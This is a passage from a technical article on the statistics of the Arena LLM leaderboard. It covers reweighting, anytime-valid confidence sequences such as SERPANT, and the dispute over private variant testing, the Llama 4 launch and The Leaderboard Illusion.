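Arena maintains that it already has a correction, stating in its policy that its regression uses reweighting so that scores remain unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". The reweighting dates from July 2025, when LMArena began to weight battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear".

LMArena's descriptions do not make clear whether a battle's weight depends on how often its two models have been compared with each other or on how many battles each has been in overall. The changelog's wording suggests that it depends on the pair, but LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank, the package that computes the leaderboard, describes the weighting as fair treatment for models with fewer battles.

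The weights appear to come from battle counts, not sampling probabilities. In the example on LMArena's package page, a user supplies only three columns, the two model names and the winner, so any weight in such a fit has to come from counting battles. None of LMArena's descriptions of the method mentions recording the probability of a battle when the platform draws it.

Count weights can't remove the bias from adaptive sampling, whether they count pairs or models. Under both readings, all the battles between models i and j get the same weight, cᵢⱼ. The quantity that the fit maximises is then

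Σ over pairs i < j of cᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ [ q̂ᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − q̂ᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ) ]

where q̂ᵢⱼ is the raw share of battles that i won against j. The weights change how much each pair matters but leave q̂ᵢⱼ as it was. If that win rate is too low on average because the platform stopped showing the pair after bad luck, the fit takes in the low figure at full strength. In the two-vote example, every vote belongs to one pair, so the weights cancel and the fitted win rate still averages 0.40. Equation 7 of the 2024 paper has the same limitation if P(a) is one fixed number per pair. A correction has to distinguish a battle that was likely when it happened from one between the same models that was not.

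Weighting cannot make up for votes that the platform never collected. A retired model has a sampling probability of zero, so it receives no new votes to weight.

The policy statement holds in large samples if the platform sets its sampling probabilities without using the votes. When the Bradley-Terry formula is only an approximation, the scores from an unweighted fit depend on which pairs the platform shows most. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's count makes every pair that has met count equally, so the scores estimate the same quantity whatever those probabilities are. The statement is wrong for adaptive rules, though the error is small for an established model on the main board. In the simple cases worked out earlier, giving the top ten triple weight lowered a score by about half a point, while retiring models based on their scores produced a bias of more than two points.

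LMArena's stated reason for the weights was uneven vote counts, not adaptive bias. New models inevitably have fewer votes than established ones, and deprecated models can't collect more, so an unweighted leaderboard would represent some models better than others. LMArena used the weights even though it reported that they increase the variance of the scores, widen the intervals and produce more ties in the ranking, especially on boards with fewer votes per model, such as the one for images.

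Weighting battles so that every pair counts equally can widen the interval. Suppose a new model plays 3,000 even battles against 59 opponents of known strength, and meets each of the top ten three times as often as each of the others. Its interval is ±12.4 points without weights and ±13.5 with them. If it instead meets one opponent only once and the other 58 equally often, that one battle carries as much weight as about 52 battles against any other opponent, and the weighted interval is ±16.8. Capping the weights would prevent this, but that pair would then count less than the others.

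### Designing the sampling to make correction possible

Platforms can avoid much of this difficulty by changing how they draw pairs. The simplest change is a floor under every pair's probability:

Pₜ(a) = (1 − ε) × (the platform's own rule) + ε / (number of pairs)

Sixty models form 1,770 pairs. If ε is 0.1, every pair has at least a 1 in 17,700 chance of being chosen for each battle. A vote's inverse-probability weight is then at most 10 times what it would be if all pairs were equally likely, and its square-root weight at most 3.2 times. LMArena's 2025 weights already met this minimum for active models, since two ordinary models had about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being paired. Proximity sampling does not meet it, because it never pairs models whose scores are far apart.

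A platform can implement the formula in two steps. For each battle, it first decides at random whether to ignore its own rule, which it does with probability ε. If it ignores the rule, it draws a pair with equal chances for all pairs and marks the battle. The marked battles form a reserve that no earlier vote has influenced. This reserve is more valuable than the floor because an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to it alone needs no correction, provided that the list of models and the closing date don't depend on the votes.

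The reserve is small, so it works better as an audit than as a replacement for the leaderboard. A model with 30,000 votes might have 3,000 in the reserve, which widens its interval from ±3.9 to at least ±12.4 points. Comparing its two scores could therefore reveal only a large bias. Comparing many models together is more sensitive. With 50 models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, an auditor could detect if the scale were stretched by about 4%, far less than the roughly threefold stretching in the adaptive marking of school essays.

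The battles that Arena makes from a tenth of its ordinary chats resemble such a reserve, because LMArena describes their models as "randomly sampled". It does not specify whether every pair is equally likely to be chosen, which a reserve requires. The prompts in these battles are also longer, harder and more often about coding than those in the rest, so a gap between their scores and the main leaderboard's could come from the prompts rather than the sampling.

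Changing the sampling rule only on fixed dates would help even without recorded probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that in batched experiments, the standardised estimates from separate batches are jointly normal in large samples, even though the data from one batch determine the sampling in the next. If Arena updated its top ten once a month, an analyst could estimate a model's score separately from each month's votes and combine the standardised results with weights chosen in advance. In the example of two tied models, weighting the two periods' standardised results equally gives the same interval as square-root weighting.

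Retirement needs a separate remedy because the platform can't keep serving every old model. After deciding to retire a model, the platform could collect a final batch of votes of fixed size and publish the score from that batch. In the earlier example, a model whose true score equalled the cut-off left the leaderboard with a score 5.1 points too low on average. A score based only on 3,000 final votes against opponents of known strength would have almost no bias and an interval of ±12.4 points. Pooling those votes with the first 3,000 would narrow the interval but leave the score about 2.5 points too low on average.

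These measures make Arena somewhat worse for visitors. A reserve of 10% would replace some battles between leading models, which Arena favours to improve user experience, with battles between weaker ones.

Publishing the probabilities does not have this drawback. The software either computes the probability of each draw or could compute it from its own weights, and storing it adds one number to each record. The votes and model identities that LMArena promised to release in 2025 are enough to reproduce the published scores, but not to calculate square-root weights.

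## Intervals that hold however often the leaderboard is read

Square-root weights make an interval reliable on one date, which the operator must fix before seeing the votes. A live leaderboard such as Arena has no such date, because visitors can read it at any time. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena itself also monitored a new model's interval to decide when to end the test. Some statisticians therefore argue that leaderboards need anytime-valid methods, which keep their stated error rate at all sample sizes at once, however often people check the interval and whatever their reason for stopping the test.

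### What two hundred looks do to a 5% error rate

Evaluators often keep updating a confidence interval until it meets some target, such as a set width. Zhou, Ye and colleagues warn in *CELEUS* that such intervals may not have their claimed 95% coverage. Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this problem in *Rank Confidence Sequences* using simulated test scores. Six equally accurate models answered the same 2,000 questions, and a standard method computed which ranks each model might hold, with a nominal 5% chance of making any false statement.

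With one look planned in advance, the method produced a false statement in 3.3% of runs using McNemar's exact test and 3.6% using a paired z-test. With 200 evenly spaced looks, it produced at least one false statement in 30% of runs using McNemar's test and 51% using the z-test. The normal approximation did not cause this increase, because the two tests had similarly low error rates with a single look.

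Exact ties are the worst case. When Khosravi and Huo gave the closest models gaps of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, the two rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%. On real results for twenty leading models, repeated looks led to false statements in at most 4% of runs, except with one test that did not suit its data. The crowded ranks around tenth place on Arena are closer to the simulated ties. LMArena bases each model's published rank spread on ordinary score intervals, so repeated looks make it less reliable too.

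The same problem affected LMArena's 2025 rule for ending a test once the intervals separated. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as a rival whose score is known. The chance of a false difference is 5% with a single check at 3,000 votes, 8% with checks at 1,500 and 3,000 votes, and 19% with ten checks, one after every 300 votes. The interval at 300 votes is ±39 points, so if the test ends at the first of those ten checks, the published score is at least 39 points off. Arena's 2026 minimum of 1,000 votes prevents errors that large from ending a test. With no upper limit on votes, an ordinary interval is certain to exclude the true score eventually.

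The case for ordinary intervals is that most readers look once. A reader who checks the leaderboard on a date chosen without regard to the votes gets the coverage of a single look. That coverage is not guaranteed when the timing depends on the data, as when someone ends a test or announces a new leader because of the current results. The same problem affects a reader who visits only once, after hearing that the top spot has changed hands.

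### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Anytime-valid methods usually measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. Suppose the question is whether model A beats model B in more than half of their battles. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each battle between the two, stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on A at even odds. After battle t the wealth is

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(2yₜ − 1))

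where yₜ is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and 0.5 for a tie, which returns the stake. If A wins at most half the time, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and the expected wealth never rises above one. A gambler who grows rich anyway has found evidence that A is better.

Wealth of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis, whatever the stopping rule. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so rejecting the null at that point has a false-positive rate of at most α.

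To prove this, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is still at most one unit. So the gambler can reach 20 units at most one time in 20, because doing so more often would raise the expected wealth above one. A platform can therefore check the wealth after every vote and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever declaring this wrongly.

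The guarantee also holds when the platform chooses pairs based on past votes. When it shows some other pair, the gambler doesn't bet and the wealth doesn't change. When it shows A and B, the vote hasn't happened yet, so a bet on it is fair or worse under the null hypothesis, whatever led the platform to pick that pair. The argument doesn't require the stability condition, a minimum sampling probability or a record of the probabilities. If A or B is retired, the wealth stops changing. The guarantee would fail if the choice of pair depended on information about that particular vote, for example if the platform read a prompt, recognised a type that A handles well and only then matched A with B.

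The same game gives an interval. For every possible win rate p, a separate gambler bets against the claim that p is the true rate, and the interval contains every p whose gambler has less than 20 units. This running interval is called a confidence sequence, and the probability that it always contains the true rate is at least 95%. In the earlier example of a model 12 points above a retirement cut-off, ordinary intervals had 92.6% coverage. A confidence sequence would have at least 95% under that or any other retirement rule.

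### Sixty-five wins in a hundred

The gambler does not know how much better A might be, so no single stake is right. One solution is to split the starting unit evenly among all possible win rates from 0% to 100% and let each share bet as if its own rate were true. After w wins in n battles, the total is

E = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, w))

where C(n, w) is the number of orders in which w wins can fall among n battles. The same total comes from a gambler who, before each battle, predicts a win for A with probability (w + 1) / (n + 2) and stakes accordingly. That gambler risks nothing on the first battle. If A wins it, the prediction rises to two-thirds and the next stake is a third of the wealth.

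Suppose A wins 65 of 100 battles. The formula gives about 11.5, short of the 20 needed to reject a fair coin at the 5% level. An ordinary z-test on the same record gives a p-value of about 0.003, since A is three standard errors above an even split. At 100 battles, the gambler needs 66 wins to reject, compared with 60 for someone who planned a single look.

The even split tests whether the two models are exactly equal, because it puts half of the money on B. To certify that A is better, the gambler must spread the unit only over win rates above 50%, which makes the same 65 wins worth 22.9. But a leaderboard would also have to test whether B is better, and splitting the 5% between the two directions raises the threshold to 40, so the record is still not enough.

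The threshold for each e-process rises with the number of models. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, and the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among them, so each e-process must reach 380 / 0.05 = 7,600. Reaching that threshold in 100 battles takes 73 wins, whereas a single planned look with the same correction requires 69.

### SERPANT, a method built for battles

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to arenas in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*. They argue that adaptive sampling and continuous monitoring make existing ranking procedures "largely heuristic", and propose a replacement called SERPANT, which tests each ordered pair of models with its own e-process. SERPANT keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false claim among many, below the chosen level at every moment of monitoring.

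According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT tests each ordered pair of M models at level α / (M(M − 1)), the Bonferroni rule behind the figure of 7,600. Once it has certified that A is better than B and B is better than C, it infers by transitivity that A is better than C, without requiring direct evidence. Counting the certified pairs then gives limits on each model's rank. If five models are certified above A, its rank is sixth or lower, and if three of 20 models are certified below A, its rank is 17th or higher.

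The transitivity step assumes that voters' preferences don't form a cycle. If voters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the direct claims are still valid, but the one added by transitivity is false.

SERPANT also uses past results to choose which models to compare next, as in a tournament, and it concentrates votes on the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. Choosing comparisons by score in this way undermines ordinary intervals, but an e-process remains valid. Gu and colleagues extend the method to finding the best k models, and they count lower annotation costs among its main benefits, since voting on a pair can stop once there is enough evidence.

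Concentrating the votes matters here because an e-process for a pair uses only battles between those two models, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit also uses their battles with other models. The table gives the number of head-to-head battles needed to certify the better of two models on a leaderboard of 20, assuming that the observed win rate matches the true one and there are no ties. The gambler spreads the initial unit evenly over win rates above 50%.

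| True gap (Elo points) | Win rate | Battles with one planned look | Battles with unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 170 | 270 |
| 50 | 57% | 650 | 1,130 |
| 7 | 51% | 32,800 | 66,900 |

A 7-point gap separated Arena's top two models in November 2026. In the earlier example with LMArena's 2025 weights and 60 available models, any two top-ten models meet about once in 416 battles, so 66,900 meetings would take about 28 million battles across the platform. A Bradley-Terry fit with one planned look and the same correction would need about 66,000 votes for each model against all opponents, or roughly a million battles. An arena that adopted SERPANT would therefore have to change its pairing so that the closest contenders meet far more often, which visitors might not enjoy.

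### Shared test items and rank confidence sequences

Many leaderboards score every model on the same questions, without battles. Khosravi and Huo designed a method for these. A model's ability is its average score, so the models always have one definite order, possibly with ties. The method starts with all possible orderings, 13 for three models and 545,835 for eight, and discards those that the data contradict. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. If a proposed ordering were true, none of the gamblers who bet against it should build up much wealth, so the method averages their wealth and discards the ordering when the average reaches 1/α. It reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

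One of their examples shows how this improves on Bonferroni. Three models are tested at a 10% error rate, so Bonferroni requires a wealth of 60. The gambler who bets on A over C has 60 units, the one who bets on A over B has 42, the one who bets on B over C has 5, and the other three have nothing. Bonferroni therefore certifies only A over C. The method also certifies A over B, because in each of the eight orderings (of 13, counting ties) that don't put A above B, the gamblers whose bets are wrong have an average wealth of at least 10, the required level. Six of these orderings also rank C level with or above A, so the average includes the 60 units and is at least 60 / 6 = 10. The other two are B above A above C, where the average is 42 / 3 = 14, and A and B tied above C, where it is 42 / 4 = 10.5.

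The gain in practice is modest. In simulations with six models, the full method certified about 7% more true comparisons than Bonferroni after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000. The size of the bets mattered much more, because large bets on a small advantage lose money in the long run. For models whose accuracies differed by about two percentage points, a gambler who always staked 25% certified 7 of 15 true comparisons after 20,000 questions, while one who spread the money over stakes from 3% to 50% certified 14.

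To separate its top models, an arena would need stakes even smaller than 3% of the gambler's wealth. If every battle has a winner, a gambler who never stakes less than 3% eventually sees their wealth shrink for any gap below about 5 Elo points, and the platform might never certify the better model however many votes it collected.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on published results for 395 models across six benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions, half of the questions were enough to certify 86% of all true comparisons, and 50% of those among the twenty highest-scoring models. The method can also stop evaluating a model once what we want to know about it is settled. Deciding whether each of the 395 models was in the top three took 6.2% of the work of a full MMLU evaluation. In a simulation with 20 models, dropping models one by one took 22% of the work of a full evaluation,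 while stopping them all together required 84%.

Three requirements prevent the method from being used on a platform like Arena. Each model must have a single ability that determines its place in every comparison, which battles do not guarantee. The order of the questions must not depend on the answers. And the list of models must be complete before the data arrive, because each new model multiplies the possible orderings. The last requirement also affects SERPANT's Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of pairs. A platform could reserve part of the error rate for future models. Planning for 400 models instead of 20 would raise the threshold that wealth must reach from 7,600 to about 3.2 million. But wealth grows exponentially when one model is better, so with well-chosen stakes this would take only about 70% more battles per pair.

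### When the questions are not interchangeable

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that SERPANT and similar methods assume a stream of independent, identically distributed items. On a fixed benchmark, one model may be much better on some questions and much worse on others, with no advantage overall. If the questions that favour it come first, the test can accumulate strong evidence against the null hypothesis about the average even though that hypothesis is true. Answers within one long conversation may also depend on one another, so one lucky turn counts several times.

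Gao and colleagues simulated ten models on 100 questions, with 500 runs for each setting. A version of SERPANT adapted to benchmark scores controlled its error when the items were identically distributed, but it could report false advantages when the models' strengths varied across questions or when answers came in dependent groups. Gao and colleagues also split 20 runs of the same model into two groups of ten and compared them as if they were different models. The adapted SERPANT declared one group better more often than their own method did. Neither test measures how SERPANT performs in an arena, because its designers built it for human preferences, not for average scores on a fixed list of questions.

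Their alternative, BB-EDGE, has each model answer the whole benchmark repeatedly. It divides the questions into blocks that the evaluator can treat as independent, such as separate conversations, and bets on each block in proportion to its share of the benchmark. Gao and colleagues prove that, under their linear criterion, only proportional bets rule out an expected gain whenever a model has no average advantage, however its strengths vary across blocks. BB-EDGE then corrects for multiple comparisons with a stepwise method instead of plain Bonferroni. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it settled 41 of 45 model pairs after two complete runs, while the fastest rival method with the same guarantee needed six. The evaluator has to collect the data in a way that makes the blocks and runs independent. Runs that share a cache, for instance, may not be independent even if their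 random seeds differ.

A weaker form of the objection applies to arenas, because their prompts come from users and the mix of users can change. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on writing prompts, and the two kinds are equally common over a year. If 300 coding battles arrive in a row, A will typically win about 180. A gambler who spreads the unit over win rates above 50% then has about 59 units, more than the 40 needed for a two-model board, even though neither model is better over the year. A shift of this kind occurred in May 2026, when Arena began counting battles from ordinary chats.

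Strictly, the gambler's wealth tests whether A's chance was at most half in every battle, so a large wealth shows only that A was favoured in some of them. A small change to the bet gives a more useful claim. In place of the factor 1 + λ(2y − 1), the platform can multiply the wealth by

exp(λ(2y − 1) − λ²/2)

with the stake λ fixed in advance, or with the unit split among several fixed stakes. For any sequence of win chances, reaching the bar then certifies that A's average chance over the battles so far was above half, with the usual error rate. The penalty λ²/2 costs almost nothing when the models are close, because small bets lose about that much to chance anyway.

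### The price of unlimited looks

This protection requires more votes, and how many more depends on when someone looks. Khosravi and Huo compared their method, checked 200 times, with ordinary methods checked once, after 2,000 simulated questions. With two tied pairs among six models, the ordinary methods certified 12.98 of 13 true comparisons on average and theirs certified 12.79. The gap was larger early on. After a quarter of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the ordinary method had certified 35% of the true comparisons among all 395 models and theirs had certified 19%. By the halfway point, theirs was slightly ahead, at 55% against 53%.

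Results from the later part of a benchmark don't carry over to arenas, which can keep collecting votes indefinitely. Khosravi and Huo's method uses the fact that a benchmark has a last question, so a lead becomes certain once the remaining questions can't overturn it.

In the earlier example of a new model with 3,000 even battles, the ordinary interval for the score is ±12.4 Elo points, while a confidence sequence that splits the bets evenly over all win rates gives ±23.3. Concentrating the bets on the win rates most relevant at 3,000 votes can reduce this to about ±19, which is about 55% wider than the ordinary interval and close to the best this type of method can do at that size. At 30,000 votes, the even split gives ±8.0, compared with ±3.9 for the ordinary interval.

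A platform that can limit itself to scheduled looks can use narrower intervals than one whose intervals must hold at every look. Group-sequential designs, long used in clinical trials, fix the number of looks beforehand and apply a stricter threshold at each. For ten equally spaced looks, replacing 1.96 with about 2.56 restores the 5% error rate and makes the interval about 30% wider. The method relies on the normal approximation, so under adaptive pairing it still needs the stability condition or the square-root weights. The operator also cannot add an unplanned eleventh look. In the 20-model simulation, which tested whether each model was in the top three, an uncorrected design of this kind settled the question in 56% of runs, against 99% for Khosravi and Huo's method, partly because it could not use the end of the benchmark.

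### Does choosing the next comparison save votes?

An e-process permits adaptive sampling but does not make it efficient. In July 2026, researchers built confidence sequences for a new model's score on a fixed set of questions and tried several rules for picking the next question. The simplest, drawing questions uniformly at random, sometimes beat the adaptive rules, which relied on predictions from older models' results. The sequences narrowed more slowly when those predictions were wrong or when the rule concentrated heavily on a few questions.

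Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, needed far fewer model queries for a different task, identifying the best five of 15 models. Their method, PACE, gives each possible group of five its own e-process and discards the group when its wealth reaches 1/α. It needs no Bonferroni correction for the 3,003 groups, because a wrong answer requires the true group to be discarded and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that one event. PACE sends each new question mainly to the models whose membership is still in doubt, and occasionally to every model. Across six benchmarks, it used 35.5% to 38.4% fewer model queries than rank confidence sequences with models dropping out. It used 45.6% to 68.4% fewer when deciding whether one chosen model belonged in the top group.

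These results are compatible. Choosing which questions to ask helps only if the platform can predict which ones will be informative. Choosing which models to test helps because it soon becomes clear from the data that most models are nowhere near the cut-off. When an arena chooses which pairs to compare, it is choosing models. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which uses Arena as its motivating example, gives an adaptive rule for finding the best k models and proves it asymptotically optimal. A practitioner could use such a rule to reduce a long leaderboard to a few finalists and test those more carefully on their own task.

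The narrower question also takes less evidence to answer. A buyer who only wants to know whether a model is among the best five does not need the order of the other 45, so a platform that answers a few questions of this kind can concentrate its votes near one boundary, such as the one between fifth and sixth place.

### What a certified preference covers

When SERPANT certifies A over B, it certifies that voters preferred A to B more than half the time, given the platform's voters, prompts and filters. The certification does not show how large the lead is. With enough votes, SERPANT certifies a 51% preference as well as a 70% one, whereas a confidence sequence for the pair's win rate would distinguish them.

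Any bias in the votes also affects the claim. LMArena found such biases in battles that begin as ordinary chats, and the Bradley-Terry fit now has terms for them. A plain e-process has no such terms, so using one could lead a platform to certify a preference that a bias had created. A platform that knows the size of a bias can correct for it by offering the gambler correspondingly worse odds.

An anytime-valid interval for a Bradley-Terry score is possible too. Instead of betting on win rates, the gambler spreads the money over possible scores, and the wealth against a score θ is

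E(θ) = average over candidate scores θ′ of [ probability of the votes under θ′ / probability of the votes under θ ]

The sampling probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, as they do when maximising the likelihood, so the platform can compute the interval without recording them. When many scores are unknown, the platform can use the largest denominator that any values of the other scores allow, which keeps the guarantee but widens the interval. This version can use battles with every opponent, so it would depend much less on waiting for two particular models to meet. However, its guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being exactly right, which SERPANT's direct comparisons do not assume.

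## Private testing and the dispute over selective publication

Square-root weights and e-processes protect the scores of models on the leaderboard, but they don't account for models that a developer tested on the platform and then withdrew. Some critics of Arena think this selective publication causes more error than adaptive sampling does, and simple calculations often support this view. In the simple cases worked out so far, the platform's sampling rules biased a score by two or three points at most. A developer who tests 50 equally good models and releases the one with the best score can expect that score to be about 14 points too high.

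Arena lets developers test unreleased models, called private variants. Visitors see each variant under an anonymous label, and Arena shows its score only to the developer. The practice became controversial in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models.

### The Llama 4 launch

Meta announced that one of its new models, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. That put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the ranked model was not the one people could download. Meta had entered what it called an "experimental chat version".

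The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second, but fell to fifth under style control, which adjusts the fit for the length and formatting of answers. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

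Arena complained that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced on a blog by the programmer Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports.

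No correction to the interval would have helped here. The interval around 1417 may well have contained the experimental version's true score, but readers could not download that version. The fall of 30 places probably reflects a real difference between the two models, because Meta had tuned only one of them for Arena's voters.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, researchers from Cohere Labs and several universities and institutes published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which describes Llama 4 as one case of a wider practice. Cohere Labs belongs to an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and the researchers disclose this. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than its proprietary rivals.

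The researchers combined battle records and leaderboard snapshots covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so they also wrote a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The script asked each model who had trained it, and voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the ranking. The answers are imperfect evidence because a model can misstate its origin, and 14 private variants gave no usable answer.

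Meta had 27 private variants on the main board in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision board. Google had ten and Amazon seven. The script found none from academic laboratories.

The same battles showed how often Arena picked each model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview appeared in 34 of the 100 battles sampled on February 28, and a private Google variant appeared in 52 of 152 on January 31, a rate of 34% for each. The highest daily rate for any model from Allen AI, a non-profit institute, was 3.4% (6 of 175 battles). In their public summary, the researchers describe this as a tenfold gap between proprietary and academic providers.

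These peaks exaggerate the gap somewhat. A count of 34 in 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the highest of many noisy daily rates tends to be too high. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference. The GPT-4.5 preview peaked the day after its launch, so part of the difference comes from the extra weight for new models. But the weights that Arena published in May 2025 would put a new model in only about 11% of battles if 60 models were available, so either the weights were steeper in early 2025 or far fewer models were in rotation.

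Extra battles give a model's developer more data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To test how such data affects performance, they trained a small model three times, with Arena-style data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. Its win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions did not improve.

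Retirement was also uneven. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025. The researchers call these silent deprecations. They affected about 88% of models with open weights or open source code and 80% of proprietary models, a much smaller gap than in sampling. When the researchers simulated retiring one of four models just before the mix of prompts changed, the final order of the four differed from the order when all of them stayed.

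### Two copies of one model

The study's most direct test of selection used Cohere's own models. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

The intervals were roughly ±21 points, so each score had a standard error of about 11 points and the gap between them had one of about 15. Two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. A gap of that size is therefore ordinary noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from it. With two copies of the same model, the higher score is about 6 points too high on average.

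The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The researchers describe these as the highest and lowest scores the two versions obtained, so chance may have played a larger role.

### Arena's reply

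Arena disputed most of the findings, with the following results.

Arena reported scores of 1069 and 1054 for the identical copies and pointed out that their intervals overlap, which the calculation above confirms. But the overlap doesn't answer the objection, because the researchers had presented the test as a measure of what a developer gains by keeping whichever copy happened to score higher.

Arena denied giving large companies preferential treatment. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This comparison leaves out Meta, for which the researchers counted 43 such models. Arena also denied that the policy was unstated, saying its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It still promised that a future version of the policy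 would state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants.

Two of the disagreements are about definitions. The first draft gave open-source models a share of 8.8%, while Arena gave open models 40.9%. The smaller figure excludes models such as Llama, which have downloadable weights but restrictive licences. The revised study reports 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight models with restrictive licences, which together are close to Arena's total. Arena also rejected the claim that its data produced a 112% performance gain, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes. The 112% is the relative rise in win rate on ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, so it does not measure a gain on the leaderboard.

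The main dispute was over a simulation in which private testing raised a provider's best score by about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary variance determined the result. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real battles, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which it said fades as new votes arrive. Arena also objected that the researchers had mixed the winning variant's luck with its real superiority. It sees nothing wrong with gains from real superiority, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

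Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought that Arena's first response avoided the main point. Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases, but a provider that tests dozens of variants can use their scores to choose which one to release. Willison asked for a footnote to each leading score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those the provider dropped.

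The researchers kept their main findings and revised their figures. They now estimate a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one summary box still gives 100 points for ten. In a new appendix, they estimate a gain of 17.7 points from 50 identical variants and about 56 points from 50 variants that differ in quality. In their slides for the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues still listed the hand-picking of scores as their first finding.

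### The best of fifty

Suppose that a developer tests N variants with exactly the same true score, and that each has 3,000 votes and the standard error of 6.3 points from the earlier example. The highest of N such scores exceeds the true one on average by

overestimate = 6.3 × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. The best of 50 equal variants therefore gets a score about 14 points too high, which is a winner's curse.

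The 17.7 points in the researchers' appendix come from replacing m(N) with √(2 ln N), an upper bound that is 2.80 for 50 variants. Ties probably explain why Arena's figure is 11 points rather than 14, since they would cut the overestimate to 11.7 if they made up a third of the battles. So the two sides nearly agree on the effect for identical variants. The 11-point effect, which Arena describes as tiny in its note, is larger than the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

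The disagreement begins when the variants' true scores differ. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of τ points around the family's average, and a measured score has a standard error of σ. The winner's measured score then exceeds the family average by m(N) × √(τ² + σ²). Part of that lead comes from measurement error, but a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) reflects a higher true score, because the developer has probably picked one of the better variants.

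| Variants | Votes each | True spread τ (points) | Winner's lead over the family average | Real part | Overestimate | Overestimate after as many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 3,000 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 24.7 | 0 | 24.7 | 12.4 |
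| 50 | 3,000 | 10 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 20 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 26 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Arena's figure is correct for the error in the published score when the variants are nearly identical and each has about 3,000 votes. The researchers' figure of 50 points for 20 variants requires the variants' true scores to have a spread of about 26 points, in which case nearly all of the lead is real. Luck alone could produce a 100-point lead from 50 variants only if each had about 60 votes.

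There is little evidence on how much real variants differ. The two versions of Aya Vision 32B were 38 points apart, which suggests a spread of roughly 24 points after subtracting the noise. This is close to the spread required in the researchers' simulation, but the estimate rests on one pair that they had chosen to look different. If the spread is typically that large, the developer benefits mainly by finding a model that voters really prefer. A competitor that can test only one variant lacks this advantage, but the interval around the released model's score remains nearly correct. A difficulty remains, as with Llama 4, because voters may prefer a variant for its formatting.

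### What selection does to the interval
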